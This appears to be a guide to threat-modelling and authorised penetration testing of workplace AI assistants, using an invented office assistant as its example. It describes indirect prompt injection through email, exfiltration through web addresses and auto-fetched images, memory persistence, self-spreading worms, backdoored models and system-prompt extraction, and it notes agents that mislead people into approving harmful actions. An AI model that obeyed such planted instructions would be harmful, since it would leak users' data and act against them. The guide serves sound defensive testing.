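# How to find and test for attacks on deployed AI assistants

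## The parts of an AI assistant and what attackers want from it

An AI assistant is a product in which a language model answers a person's requests and may also read data and take actions on their behalf. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text piece by piece. Many early assistants could only hold a conversation. Newer ones search mailboxes, edit files, browse the web and run commands, often taking several steps without asking the user anything in between. The organisation that puts an assistant into use is its deployer. It often rents the model from another company, the model's supplier.

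Deployers should expect three kinds of attack. The first uses manipulated inputs to make the assistant act against its user. The second takes over a device or an account. The third uses requests that make the assistant slow, expensive to run or unavailable.

Suppose a company deploys an office assistant for its 500 employees. The assistant reads their mail and calendars, searches company documents and the web, and keeps notes between conversations. It can also send mail and run commands on their laptops.

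### The path of one request

An employee asks the assistant to find the latest email from a packaging firm, check the delivery date in it against the contract, and reply. Before the model runs, ordinary software assembles the context, which is all the text, images or sound that the model receives for one step. The model reads text as tokens, which are often only parts of words, and suppliers usually charge by the number of tokens read and written.

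The context begins with the system instructions, or system prompt, in which the deployer describes the assistant's job and its limits. The employee's message comes next. The software may then search the company's files for passages relevant to the request and add the best matches, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. It also adds memory, which here means notes from earlier conversations, such as a note that this employee wants short replies.

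The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so it writes a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a function and its inputs, such as a mail search for the packaging firm's name. A tool is any function the assistant can call this way. The surrounding software runs the search with the employee's permissions and adds the tool result, here the text of the mail, to the context. The model reads the longer context and writes another call for the contract, then one that sends the answer. The loop ends when the model replies to the employee instead of writing another call, or when it reaches a limit the deployer has set. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines an agent as software that runs this loop, repeatedly prompting a model, acting on the output and feeding the results into the next prompt.

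The deployer's instructions, the employee's request and a stranger's email all reach the model through the same channel. NIST traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separation between instructions and data. It compares the problem to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form becomes a command to a database. The model's output can also become a command that runs without human supervision. A hostile email that enters at the second step stays in the context for every later step. If the model copies part of it into its notes, the text can return in another conversation weeks later.

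### Who controls each part

The person or company in charge of a component often didn't write the text that ends up in it. Here is who controls each component of the office assistant and who writes the text in it.

| Part | Who controls it | Whose text can get into it |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The deployer | The deployer's own staff |
| User message | The employee | The employee, and the author of anything the employee pastes |
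| Retrieved documents | The deployer, who chooses which collections to search | Anyone who can write to those collections |
| Memory | The deployer, whose software stores the notes | The employee, and anyone whose text the model read earlier |
| Model | The supplier, and in part a deployer who hosts or retrains it | The authors of the training data |
| Tools | The deployer, or the supplier of an extension | Whoever wrote the tool's description |
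| Tool results | The deployer sets the permissions but not the content | Senders of mail, authors of web pages |
| Reply | The deployer's software, which displays it | Potentially everyone above |

A deployer who rents a model over the internet has little control over it. The supplier chooses the training data, trains the model to refuse certain requests and decides when to replace it. Deployers gain more control if the supplier releases the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or lets customers train the model further. Attackers may gain control too, because either option lets someone remove the trained refusals. NIST points out that one weakness in a widely used model can affect many products. Each product also adds its own risks, such as access to a company's files.

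The deployer decides what enters the context and what a tool call can reach. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that proper controls can make a secure system out of insecure components, and that individually safe components can form a vulnerable system. The second case can easily arise in the office assistant. Mail search and a tool that fetches web pages are each harmless alone, but together they let a hostile mail direct the model to put the contents of other mails into a web address that the attacker owns.

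### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

In security, an asset is something worth protecting, such as a mailbox or the monthly computing budget. A vulnerability is a weakness through which someone could harm an asset. An exploit is a working way to use that weakness, and a threat is the possibility that someone will use it. The attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put something into a system or get something out. A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parties or components that do not trust each other equally. The packaging firm's mail crosses one when it enters the context, and a command crosses another when it reaches the laptop.

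Security specialists sort harms under three properties. Confidentiality means that only entitled people can read the data, integrity means that data and actions stay as their owners intend, and availability means that the system works when legitimate users need it. Sinha and colleagues argue that these properties still fit AI systems, although the assets now include training data and model weights. NIST uses nearly the same division, but it says privacy instead of confidentiality and adds a fourth aim, misuse enablement, in which the attacker wants the model to produce something its owner has forbidden. A jailbreak is an input that serves this aim. Misuse matters for the office assistant too, but the more pressing danger there is that an attacker will make the assistant act against the employee it works for.

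The three kinds of attack correspond only loosely to the three properties. Manipulated inputs damage integrity first, because the assistant pursues somebody else's goal. Prompt injection, the main technique, is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if it is hidden in content the assistant reads. A successful injection can also damage confidentiality and availability. NIST collects demonstrations in which planted text made a model summarise a source wrongly (integrity), sent a user's uploaded data to an attacker's web address (confidentiality), or told the model it was not allowed to use its search function (availability).

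An attacker who takes over a device or account threatens confidentiality, integrity and availability. For example, someone who controls an employee's laptop can read the files on it, alter them or lock the employee out. Overload attacks affect availability. A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable or too slow for its legitimate users. A denial-of-wallet attack leaves the service running but makes its owner pay for large amounts of unwanted computation, so the harm is financial until a spending limit cuts the service off.

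An attacker can overload an assistant without a flood of traffic, because some requests take far more computation to answer than others of the same length. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) survey these attacks in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* and stress that the final answer may still be correct. A deployer who monitors only answer quality could therefore miss the attack.

All three kinds appear in the risk ranking that the security foundation OWASP (2026) published on 3 August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the top three risks as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, in that order. Excessive agency means that an assistant has more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires, so a manipulated output can do damage. It rose from sixth place to third, and unbounded consumption,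 which covers overload and runaway cost, rose from tenth to sixth, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

OWASP ranks prompt injection first in its top ten, but it would not have made the list on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes the gap to security teams' efforts to stop prompt injection, which keep successful attacks out of public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried. The ranking reflects what practitioners worry about and is weak evidence of how often the attack succeeds.

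### Attackers by access

An attacker's options depend first on which parts of the system they can reach. NIST lists four capabilities: control of training data, query access to the model, control of resources the model reads, and control of the model itself. For a deployed assistant, it is more practical to start with the people who might have these capabilities.

**A user of the service** has query access. In the office assistant, this is any of the 500 employees, including one who is curious or about to leave for a competitor. They can try to extract the system instructions, read documents that the assistant can search but the employee isn't allowed to open, or get the assistant to call tools in ways the deployer never intended. System instructions are a poor place to keep secrets. NIST cites experiments in which a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of system prompts for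 certain combinations of model and test data.

**The author of a page or email that the assistant reads** doesn't need an account, only an employee's email address or a web page that the assistant is likely to visit. This attacker controls a resource, and the victim is usually the employee who made an innocent request. NIST also describes how such an attack could spread by itself through emails that contain instructions for the assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list. Inside the example company, the second round of emails would come from a colleague's real address.

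**The supplier of an extension** has more direct access to the assistant. An extension adds a tool, such as a connection to a travel-booking site. The tool's description and results enter the context, and its code may run with the permissions that the employee granted. The supplier may be dishonest from the start, or an attacker may compromise it. The same risks apply to the company that trained the model. Researchers have built models with hidden triggers, or backdoors, that survived both later training by customers and additional safety training.

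**Someone with stolen credentials** has an employee's password, login cookie or access key. NIST's four capabilities do not include this case, which belongs to ordinary computer security rather than attacks on machine learning. A deployer must still consider it, because the thief looks like a legitimate user and doesn't need to trick the model. The thief can ask the assistant to search the employee's mail and documents and reveal its saved notes, and can run up computing charges in the employee's name.

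Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they know the whole system, including the model's weights. In a black-box attack, they see little more than inputs and outputs, and grey-box attacks lie in between. An outsider who sends one email usually can't see how the assistant responds, but an employee can try many wordings and read the replies.

### Penetration tests, scans, evaluations and red teams

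A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break a system's security, with an agreed scope and a report of what the testers achieved. NIST's glossary entry for *penetration testing* collects several official definitions. In the most common one, assessors try to defeat a system's security features, typically under specific constraints. According to another, most tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single one. Such combinations matter a great deal for an assistant. For example, a tester might find that a web page can plant a false note in the assistant's memory, and that a week later the note influences a request that ends in a command on the laptop.

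A vulnerability scan is more mechanical. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* explains that a scanner identifies the operating systems and main applications on a machine and compares them with a database of known weaknesses. It finds outdated versions, missing patches and faulty settings, and its results can supply targets for a penetration test. It might flag an unpatched mail server on the company's network, but it would not discover that the model follows an instruction in a calendar invitation, because that weakness can't be identified from a version number. Some tools that send a model stored attack prompts are also called scanners, but they work more like the next category.

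A model evaluation runs a model through a set of test cases and scores the outcomes by a fixed rule. AgentDojo, one of the frameworks that NIST lists, measures how often text returned by a tool makes an agent carry out a malicious task. These results help a deployer compare models but provide little information about a particular company's mailboxes, permissions and extensions. NIST also warns that evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can find.

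Of these terms, "red teaming" has the least settled meaning. In computer security, NIST's glossary defines a *red team* as an authorised group that emulates an adversary against an organisation's defences, to show the effects of successful attacks and what works for the defenders. Such an exercise usually covers more than a penetration test, since it also tests the people and procedures that should notice an intruder.

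In AI, "red teaming" can refer to much narrower work. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of it as structured testing for flaws in AI systems, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's cooperation, but reports no consensus on its scope or on how to assess the results. People interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) also described it in different ways. Staff at contracting firms described it as simulated attacks to find technical risks, a risk manager compared it to content moderation done in advance, and one participant's team worked from a fixed list of keywords. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes an automated form in which one model writes the attacks, the target responds and another model judges the responses. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes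 that such automated methods blur the line between red teaming and safety benchmarks.

The two traditions have also covered different parts of the system. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones. None of the conventional papers recorded an attack on an AI component. The AI papers all did, but none reported preparatory agreements with the system's owner, scanning, or exploiting ordinary software. Published papers don't fully reflect what companies do in private, but reporting habits alone probably don't explain a gap this complete.

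Sinha and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of team should merge. They acknowledge the opposing view that AI is fundamentally different from other software, so rules borrowed from computer security could hold the younger field back. For a deployed assistant, the argument for merging is stronger than this objection, because a single attack can start in an email, pass through the model and end on a laptop. A company that orders a "red team" for its office assistant should therefore ask whether the testers will only type prompts into the model, or will also send emails to a test inbox and trace the resulting commands to the device.

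## Identifying the threats to a particular assistant

Threat modelling is the work of predicting who might attack a system, by what route and with what result. A general list of AI risks can't replace it, because the danger depends on what a particular assistant can read and do. The people doing this work need to know the system well, but they don't attack anything, so they can start before anyone has authorised a test. The work has seven steps:

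1. List the assets and the actions the assistant can take.
2. Draw how data moves through the system.
3. Mark the trust boundaries on the drawing.
4. Ask at each boundary what could go wrong.
5. Write down each threat as an attacker, an entry point, a series of steps and a harm.
6. Rank the threats.
7. Turn the highest-ranked threats into test cases.

### Assets and actions

The office assistant's obvious assets are the mailboxes, calendars and company documents it can search. The list should also include things introduced with the assistant: its notes from earlier conversations, the access keys its software uses to open mailboxes, and the monthly computing budget. Once employees depend on the assistant, their working time belongs on the list too.

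The team lists the assistant's possible actions separately and records whose permissions each one uses, whether the employee has to approve it, whether anyone can undo it, and whether it can send data out of the company. Sending mail can do that, and so can fetching a web page, because the address can contain company data. A command run on an employee's laptop can do almost anything the employee could do there.

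Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", offers a quick check for the finished list, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three conditions that together let an assistant leak data: it reads untrusted input, it has access to sensitive data and it can communicate with the outside. The office assistant meets all three with its mail tools alone.

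### Data flows and trust boundaries

A data-flow diagram has four kinds of symbol: boxes for people and systems outside, circles for programs, parallel lines for places that store data, and arrows for data in motion. The easiest way to draw one is to follow a single request, such as the question about the packaging firm's delivery date, and then add the arrows for every tool that the request didn't use. For the office assistant, the arrows are:

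- from the employee to the assistant's software (messages and anything pasted into them)
- from outside senders to the mailbox, and from the mailbox to the context
- from web pages, company documents and extensions to the context
- from the context to the model's supplier, and back again as output
- from the output to the mail server, the web and the laptop, as tool calls
- from the output to the stored notes, and from the notes to later contexts
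- from the output to the employee's screen, as the reply

The last arrow is easy to overlook. If a reply contains the address of an image, the program that displays the reply may fetch the image without the user clicking anything, which sends any data in the address to whoever hosts the image. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide by a company that sells web-security software, notes that OWASP now treats such automatic fetching as a way to leak data. Teams also tend to miss the loop that forms when the assistant sends mail to a colleague whose own assistant reads it.

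Next, the team marks the trust boundaries, some of which are inside the company. Brodt and colleagues include a 2024 demonstration against Slack AI, the assistant in a workplace chat service, in which a message in a public channel led to a leak from private ones. For the office assistant, a trust boundary therefore separates a folder that every employee can edit from the finance director's mailbox, even if both are on the same server.

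In a diagram of an assistant, each arrow into the context needs a label naming the least trusted person who can write the text it carries. An ordinary diagram would mark only one boundary, where outside mail enters the company's mail server. That is not enough for an assistant, because a stranger's mail looks internal once it is in a company mailbox.

The labels also need checking, because they can go out of date. In the ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, which Brodt and colleagues also include, researchers showed that an attacker could pay $5 for an expired web domain that the system still trusted and use it to collect customer records.

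### STRIDE and its blind spot

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999 to help developers think of threats systematically. The name is an acronym for six classes of threat. The team goes through the diagram and considers each class at each boundary.

| Class | Meaning | Example in the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be another person or component | A thief with a stolen login cookie asks the assistant for an employee's mail |
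| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | An intruder edits the assistant's stored notes |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that no record can prove | An employee denies sending a mail, and the log doesn't distinguish the employee from the assistant |
| Information disclosure | Giving data to someone not entitled to it | The document search returns a salary file to an employee who can't open it |
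| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable or too slow | A few very demanding requests hold up everyone else's |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | An employee uses the assistant's commands to become administrator of a laptop |

STRIDE works well for the ordinary software around the model, but less well when data can act as instructions. Suppose someone at the packaging firm sends a mail from their own account containing an instruction to forward a competing supplier's contract prices. The sender is genuine, so there is no spoofing. Nobody altered the mail in transit, so there is no tampering. The assistant was already allowed to read contracts and send mail, so it gained no new rights. Only information disclosure clearly fits, and an analyst who starts there will write down the leak but may never think of the mail as its cause.

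An analyst who already knows about prompt injection can fit the email into the checklist's categories, for example as tampering with the context or as elevating a stranger to the employee's level of access. Brodt and colleagues similarly stretch a conventional term when they classify jailbreaks as privilege escalation. The privilege, in their account, is the model's willingness to use abilities that its training or system instructions tell it to withhold. These readings are reasonable, but a checklist should help people find threats they don't yet know about.

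A simple remedy is to add a seventh question at every arrow into the context: what could the assistant do if it treated this text as an order from whoever wrote it? For the packaging firm's mail, it could take every action on the list that doesn't need the employee's approval.

STRIDE has two more limits here. Analysts usually apply it to one component or arrow at a time, so they can miss an attack made of several harmless-looking steps. They may also expect software to respond to the same input the same way every time. Brodt and colleagues point out that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, has an unpredictable outcome. One failed attempt therefore doesn't rule out a threat.

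### What each catalogue is for

Several organisations publish catalogues of attacks on AI systems, and these catalogues serve different purposes. A team that starts with a catalogue tends to copy its headings, so it is better to go through the diagram first and then check the catalogues for threats the team missed.

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a checklist of weaknesses for people who build products on language models. The table lists the weaknesses in their 2026 order, with the previous rank Invicti reports for each and where to look for it in the office assistant.

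| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | Where to look in the office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Mail, web pages, documents, notes |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Replies, sent mail, web requests |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Commands, and mail sent without approval |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | The model and the extensions |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | The supplier's training, and any retraining by the company |
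| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Long documents, repeated tool calls, the budget |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Wrong answers that lead to a mail or a command |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | System instructions and tool descriptions |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | The index behind the document search |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | The reply display, and text passed on as commands |

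Hidden context exposure was called system prompt leakage in 2025. Embeddings are lists of numbers that search software uses to compare passages by meaning. According to SC Media, weaknesses in the embedding layer of a system with many customers can let one customer infer what is in another's documents.

Unbounded consumption almost certainly ranks sixth in OWASP's 2026 list, though published accounts disagree. SC Media, which produced its article jointly with OWASP, lists it sixth, as do Invicti and Infosecurity Magazine. A table in Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* puts it tenth, but according to the article's text, it rose four places, which would take it from tenth to sixth, and improper output handling is tenth. Readers may also find the old order on OWASP's own site, where the list's main page still showed the 2025 entries in November 2026, according to the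 security company DeepStrike.

The method used to calculate the ranks limits their use. Invicti reports that a vote by practitioners carries three-quarters of the weight and incident data one-quarter. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. According to ReversingLabs, software classifiers sorted the incidents. Prompt injection ranks first overall because it placed higher in the vote than in the incident data. Misinformation placed near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident data.

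Neither the vote nor the incidents describe the office assistant. Improper output handling fell further than any other entry, to tenth place, but it includes the automatic image fetching described above. If the company's display program fetches images from any address, this weakness could provide the missing step in the worst attack on the assistant.

OWASP's second catalogue is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. According to Invicti, it covers models that use tools, keep memory between sessions and cause effects elsewhere, while the LLM list treats the model as a component inside an application. OWASP (2025) published the agentic list in December 2025 and linked its entries to known incidents. The first entry, agent goal hijack, refers to cases such as EchoLeak, in which an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking anything. The second entry, tool misuse, is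 when an agent uses a legitimate tool destructively.

Some entries in the agentic list describe problems that a team focused on the model would probably miss. One is human-agent trust exploitation, which the security company Tenable (2025) summarises as agents giving polished explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions. In the office assistant, this threat affects every action that an employee has to confirm. Approval is a weak control if the employee sees only the model's own description of the command. The office assistant needs both lists because it is a component in the company's software and also acts on its own.

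MITRE ATLAS is a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, run by the US non-profit MITRE. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. ATLAS describes attackers' immediate aims, called tactics, and the techniques they use to achieve them, and it includes case studies. It suits the fifth step of the procedure, in which the team describes how an attack would proceed, and it gives testers and the staff who watch for intrusions shared names for tactics and techniques.

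NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is mainly a set of definitions. It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but it doesn't rank them. It is the best of the four for settling what a word means in a contract or a report. It also covers attacks during training in detail, which matters if the company retrains a model on its own mail.

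The catalogues overlap heavily. The packaging firm's mail is prompt injection in one OWASP list and agent goal hijack in the other, so a team that copies both headings will count one threat twice. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) helps translate between catalogues by connecting 51 vulnerabilities to the controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST and MITRE.

### Writing threats as chains of steps

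"Prompt injection through email" is too vague to test. A usable threat description names the attacker, the entry point, the steps and the harm. For example, an outsider who knows an employee's address (attacker) sends an email with hidden instructions (entry point). The employee later asks about a delivery, the mail search adds the email's text to the context, and the model looks up a contract and puts part of it into a web address that the outsider owns (steps). Confidential prices leave the company (harm). A defence could stop the attack at any of these steps.

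Brodt and colleagues argue that "prompt injection" has become too broad a label for attacks that now resemble malware. They propose the term "promptware" for text, images or audio that exploit an application's language model to carry out malicious activities. Their template for the steps of such an attack has seven stages and is called a kill chain, after an older model of computer intrusions.

The first stage is initial access, which ends when the attacker's text enters the model's context. The second is privilege escalation, in which the text gets the model to do something it would normally refuse. An attack can skip this stage if it needs only actions the model would normally take. The office assistant routinely sends email, so it may not refuse an attacker's request to send one.

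The third stage, reconnaissance, comes later than in conventional attacks, where a human intruder studies the target before breaking in. Promptware can enter first and then use the model to identify which files and tools are within reach. This helps an attacker who plants text on a web page without knowing which assistants will read it.

The fourth stage, persistence, has two forms. In the weaker form, the text sits in a mailbox or document and takes effect only when a search retrieves it. In the stronger form, it gets into the assistant's memory and enters every later conversation. Persistence allows the fifth stage, command and control, in which the assistant keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker. A 2024 demonstration against ChatGPT stored a memory that made the assistant return to a public web page for updates.

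The sixth stage is lateral movement, in which the attack spreads to other programs, users or devices. Morris II, an experimental worm from March 2024, spread by making email assistants copy its text into the emails they sent. The last stage is the harm, most commonly theft of data. If the harm is a command running on a laptop, the attacker can begin a conventional attack from there.

Brodt and colleagues applied this scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Their abstract says at least 21 of these had four or more stages, and their table of cases lists 22. None of the three cases from 2023 had that many stages, compared with seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 since then. No case had more than five stages. Only one included reconnaissance, and only two had command and control through prompts.

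These figures show that multistep attacks work against real products. They are much weaker evidence of how often such attacks happen, because the cases are prominent and most are demonstrations by researchers, who have good reason to look for longer chains. The count also depends on definitions. For example, an email waiting in a mailbox counts as persistence, even though all emails do this. Excluding this weaker form of persistence lowers the number of cases with four or more stages from 22 to 17.

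Brodt and colleagues note that attackers can skip or merge the stages, and they don't claim that the stages fit every attack. For the office assistant, the stages are most useful for rechecking threats the team has already listed. After writing down the planted mail, the team can ask whether its text could also reach the notes and whether it could reach a colleague. If it could reach both, a single leak could become a lasting one that spreads through the company.

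### Ranking the threats

A common method scores each threat from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiplies the two. Researchers use risk assessments as well, as in *Invitation Is All You Need*, a study of calendar invitations that hijacked Google's assistant. The office company might score three of its threats like this:

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted mail makes the assistant send data out | 4 | 5 | 20 |
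| A malicious extension takes over a laptop | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Demanding requests stall the service | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The planted mail gets a 4 because any outsider can send it and researchers have made the attack work on similar products. The extension gets a 2 because the company approves extensions individually, so an attacker would need a dishonest or compromised supplier. An attacker can stall the service fairly easily, but work can resume when the requests stop.

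Suppose a colleague rates the likelihood of a stalled service as 4. Its score rises to 12, which puts it above the extension. Since a one-point disagreement between two sensible people can change the order, the difference between 10 and 9 is too small to justify testing one threat and leaving out the other.

The planted mail's first place is more secure, because it stays first if any single number in the table changes by one point. If every number could be wrong by one point, the planted mail would score between 12 and 25, the extension between 4 and 15, and the stalled service between 4 and 16. The last two are practically indistinguishable. The planted mail very likely belongs first, but its range overlaps the other two, so this isn't certain.

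Multiplying the scores causes a deeper problem, because numbers from 1 to 5 put things in order but don't measure the distance between them. Suppose that likelihoods of 2, 3 and 4 stand for yearly chances of 2%, 20% and 50%, and that impacts of 3 and 5 stand for losses of $50,000 and $2 million. These figures are invented, but they are compatible with the scores. The expected yearly loss is then $1 million for the planted mail, $40,000 for the extension and $10,000 for the stalled service. The planted mail's expected loss is 25 times the extension's, but its score is only twice as high. If the likelihood of a stalled service rises to 4, its score passes the extension's, even though its expected loss of $25,000 is still lower.

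Switching to money and percentages would make the company's assumptions visible and easier to challenge. It wouldn't supply the missing evidence, however, and a loss estimate that looks precise can easily be based on a guess.

Likelihood is especially hard to estimate for an attack. In the OWASP ranking, for example, the voters' view of prompt injection differed sharply from the incident record. A team that trusted recorded incidents might lower the planted mail's likelihood to 2, which would reduce its score to 10, the same as the extension's. Attackers also respond to defences, so closing one route can make an attack through another more likely.

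Scoring threats separately can also hide connections between them. The planted email could lead the assistant to install the malicious extension, and excessive permissions would make both attacks worse. A single fix might therefore reduce several scores, which the ranking doesn't show.

The scores are still useful for sorting threats into rough groups. Scoring also makes people write down their reasons, and a disagreement over a number often reveals a missing fact. In this case, the team could find out whether one employee's requests can slow down everyone else's. Threats with an impact of 5 deserve at least a basic test even if they look unlikely, because multiplying likelihood by impact can rank a rare disaster (1×5) no higher than a routine nuisance (5×1).

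### From threats to test cases

A test case turns a written threat into steps that a tester can carry out and another person can repeat. It specifies the attacker's starting position, the setup, the ordinary request that triggers the attack and the result that counts as a successful attack. The team should agree on that result before the test, or people may argue afterwards about whether a strange reply was a real failure.

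For the planted mail, the tester starts with an outside mail account and no access to the company. The setup is a test mailbox and an invented contract that contains a canary, which is a harmless, unique piece of data. If the canary appears in the wrong place, it must have crossed a boundary. A second tester plays the employee and asks about a delivery. The attack succeeds if the canary appears in a mail or web request that leaves the company.

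The tester also records how far each attempt got: whether the mail entered the context, whether the model wrote the harmful tool call, whether the software ran the call, and whether the canary left. An attempt may fail because the model did not follow the instructions in the mail, or because the model followed them and a network filter blocked the request. In the second case, only the filter stopped the attack.

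The extension and the stalled service need test cases too, since the scores can't separate them. To test the extension threat, the tester installs a harmless extension of their own and checks which files and accounts its code can reach. To test the stalled service, the tester sends a small, capped number of demanding requests to a test copy of the service and measures how long a simple request from another account waits. Untested threats stay on the list, each with the reason it wasn't tested and the name of the person who decided.

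The threat model describes the assistant as it was when the team drew the diagram. A new tool, extension or source of documents adds arrows to the diagram, and a new language model can respond differently to text that the old one ignored. After such a change, the team can update the threat model without starting again by redrawing the affected arrows, repeating the questions at their boundaries and checking whether any threat has become easier to carry out or more harmful.

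## Planning and authorising a penetration test

Testers need permission to carry out the attacks their test cases describe. Before they send the first planted email, the company has to decide what they may attack, who must agree, what they will know, where the test will run and when they must stop. It should put these decisions in writing, because a tester who breaks into a system without its owner's permission may be committing a crime, even with good intentions.

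### Which parts are in scope

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) recommends that the scope name the models and systems under test, the types of test and any exclusions. The guide divides an AI system into four areas: the model, the prompts and filters around it, the wider system of storage and connections, and its behaviour in use. A company that rents its model can't fix it, so it gains most from testing the other three areas. Nearly every test still involves the model, because an attack such as a planted email works only if the model follows the instructions in it.

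The OWASP AI Testing Guide is useful for finding gaps in the scope. It groups tests into application, model, infrastructure and data, with separate tests for direct and indirect prompt injection. Another OWASP publication, *AI security testing*, leaves out conventional penetration testing because other resources cover it. A company that followed only that publication might never test the laptop or the mail server, so the scope for the office assistant should include both conventional and AI-specific tests.

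OWASP's guide gives priority to applications that handle sensitive data or trigger business actions. That criterion fits the office assistant better than the guide's suggestion that internal applications might be less risky than external ones. Although only employees can open the assistant, anyone can send it mail, so its being internal would be a poor reason to postpone testing.

### Who must give permission

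The deployer can authorise attacks only on systems it controls. The office assistant also depends on other companies, and each has its own reason to object to the test.

| Party | Why its permission matters |
|---|---|
| Deployer | It owns the accounts, documents and laptops, and must accept the risk of disruption |
| Model supplier | Attack prompts may break its terms of use, and a suspended account would cut off all 500 employees |
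| Cloud host | Scans and heavy loads could affect other customers on the same equipment |
| Owners of connected services | An attack through an extension may reach their systems, such as a travel-booking site |

Suppliers and hosts often publish standing rules for tests. The testers should keep a copy of the current version and ask about anything it doesn't cover. The online handbook chapter *SOW, Rules of Engagement, and Onboarding* advises getting authorisation from representatives with the legal power to give it. For example, an IT manager may be able to approve a test of the organisation's laptops but not of a booking company's website.

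If a service's owner refuses permission to test it, the testers can replace the service with a stand-in that returns prepared answers. This shows how the assistant handles hostile answers, but not whether the real service is secure. The testers then list the real service as untested.

### What the testers know

Black-box testers start with only what an outsider would have. Their results show what an outsider could achieve in the same time, but they spend much of that time working out things the company could have told them. For example, they may infer which model a product uses from the way it refuses requests. OWASP's newer *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* gives this work its own phase, according to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual.

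White-box testers receive the data-flow diagram, the system instructions and the tool permissions, so they can usually find more weaknesses per day. The office company should choose this option but restrict what the testers may do in each test case. In the planted-mail test, for example, a tester who has read the system instructions may still only send email from outside. The testers should also record what inside knowledge each successful attack used. An attack that needs the exact name of an internal folder is a greater danger from a former employee than from a stranger.

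The company must also decide whether to warn the staff who watch for intrusions. An unannounced test shows whether they notice the attack, but at least one person on duty needs to know about the test, or the staff may shut down the assistant because of a harmless test email.

### Production or a copy

A test in production uses the real settings, filters and documents, so the result clearly applies to the deployed assistant. But it can expose real mail, leave false notes in an employee's stored memory and slow down everyone's work. Testing a copy of the assistant avoids most of these dangers. Testers can also reset the copy after each attempt, so that text one attack leaves in the notes doesn't influence the next.

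A test copy of the assistant gives misleading results if it differs from the production system. The document search returns only the best matches, so a planted document that it finds among 50 files in the copy might never reach the context when there are 200,000. The copy can also make an attack look harder than it is, if it has a filter that production lacks. OWASP recommends test environments that closely resemble the real one. The company can compare the model version, system instructions, permissions, filters and size of the document collection in the two systems.

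The best plan for the office assistant is to run nearly all tests on a copy and then repeat a few successful attacks in production, using only test accounts and invented data. Overload tests should stay on the copy and need their own load limits.

### Test accounts and canaries

The testers need at least two ordinary employee accounts, because they can't check whether data leaks between users with only one. They also need a private mailbox for a fictional finance director, an outside mail account, a spare laptop and a web server that records whatever the assistant sends to it. The test accounts should have the same permissions as real ones, because administrator rights would exaggerate the damage from an attack and unusually tight permissions would hide it.

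Each mailbox, folder and set of notes gets a different canary, so that testers can tell where a leaked one came from. If the company retrains a model on its own documents, it can plant canaries in those documents too. According to the security training company Practical DevSecOps, finding one of these in the model's output proves that training data has leaked.

A random string makes a good canary because it is easy to search for and unlikely to appear by chance. However, a filter that looks for card numbers would ignore it, so some canaries should have the format of the data they stand for. The model may also summarise a document without copying the string, so a missing canary doesn't prove that nothing leaked. An invented fact, such as an unusual contract price, is more likely to appear in a summary.

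### When to stop

Testers should stop an individual attack once the canary reaches the outside account, because that proves the leak and taking more data would add risk but little evidence. They should stop the whole test if real personal data appears, if they reach a system outside the scope, or if they find signs of a genuine intruder.

Testers need a phone number that someone will answer, and the company needs a quick way to disable the testers' accounts. OWASP says the rules of engagement should also cover emergency procedures and the ability to roll back changes. Rolling back includes deleting any notes the assistant made during the test.

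### A scope statement for the office assistant

The finished statement can fit on one page:

1. The testers will find out whether an outsider or an ordinary employee can make the assistant leak data, take over a laptop or hold up other users.
2. They may attack the test copy of the assistant, its mail, calendar and document search, its web and command tools, its stored notes, two test laptops and an extension of their own.
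3. They may not attack the systems of the model supplier or cloud host, the payroll system, real customers or suppliers, or employees' own devices. They may not deceive real staff.
4. They receive the data-flow diagram, system instructions and permissions. In each test case, they use only the access that the case gives the attacker.
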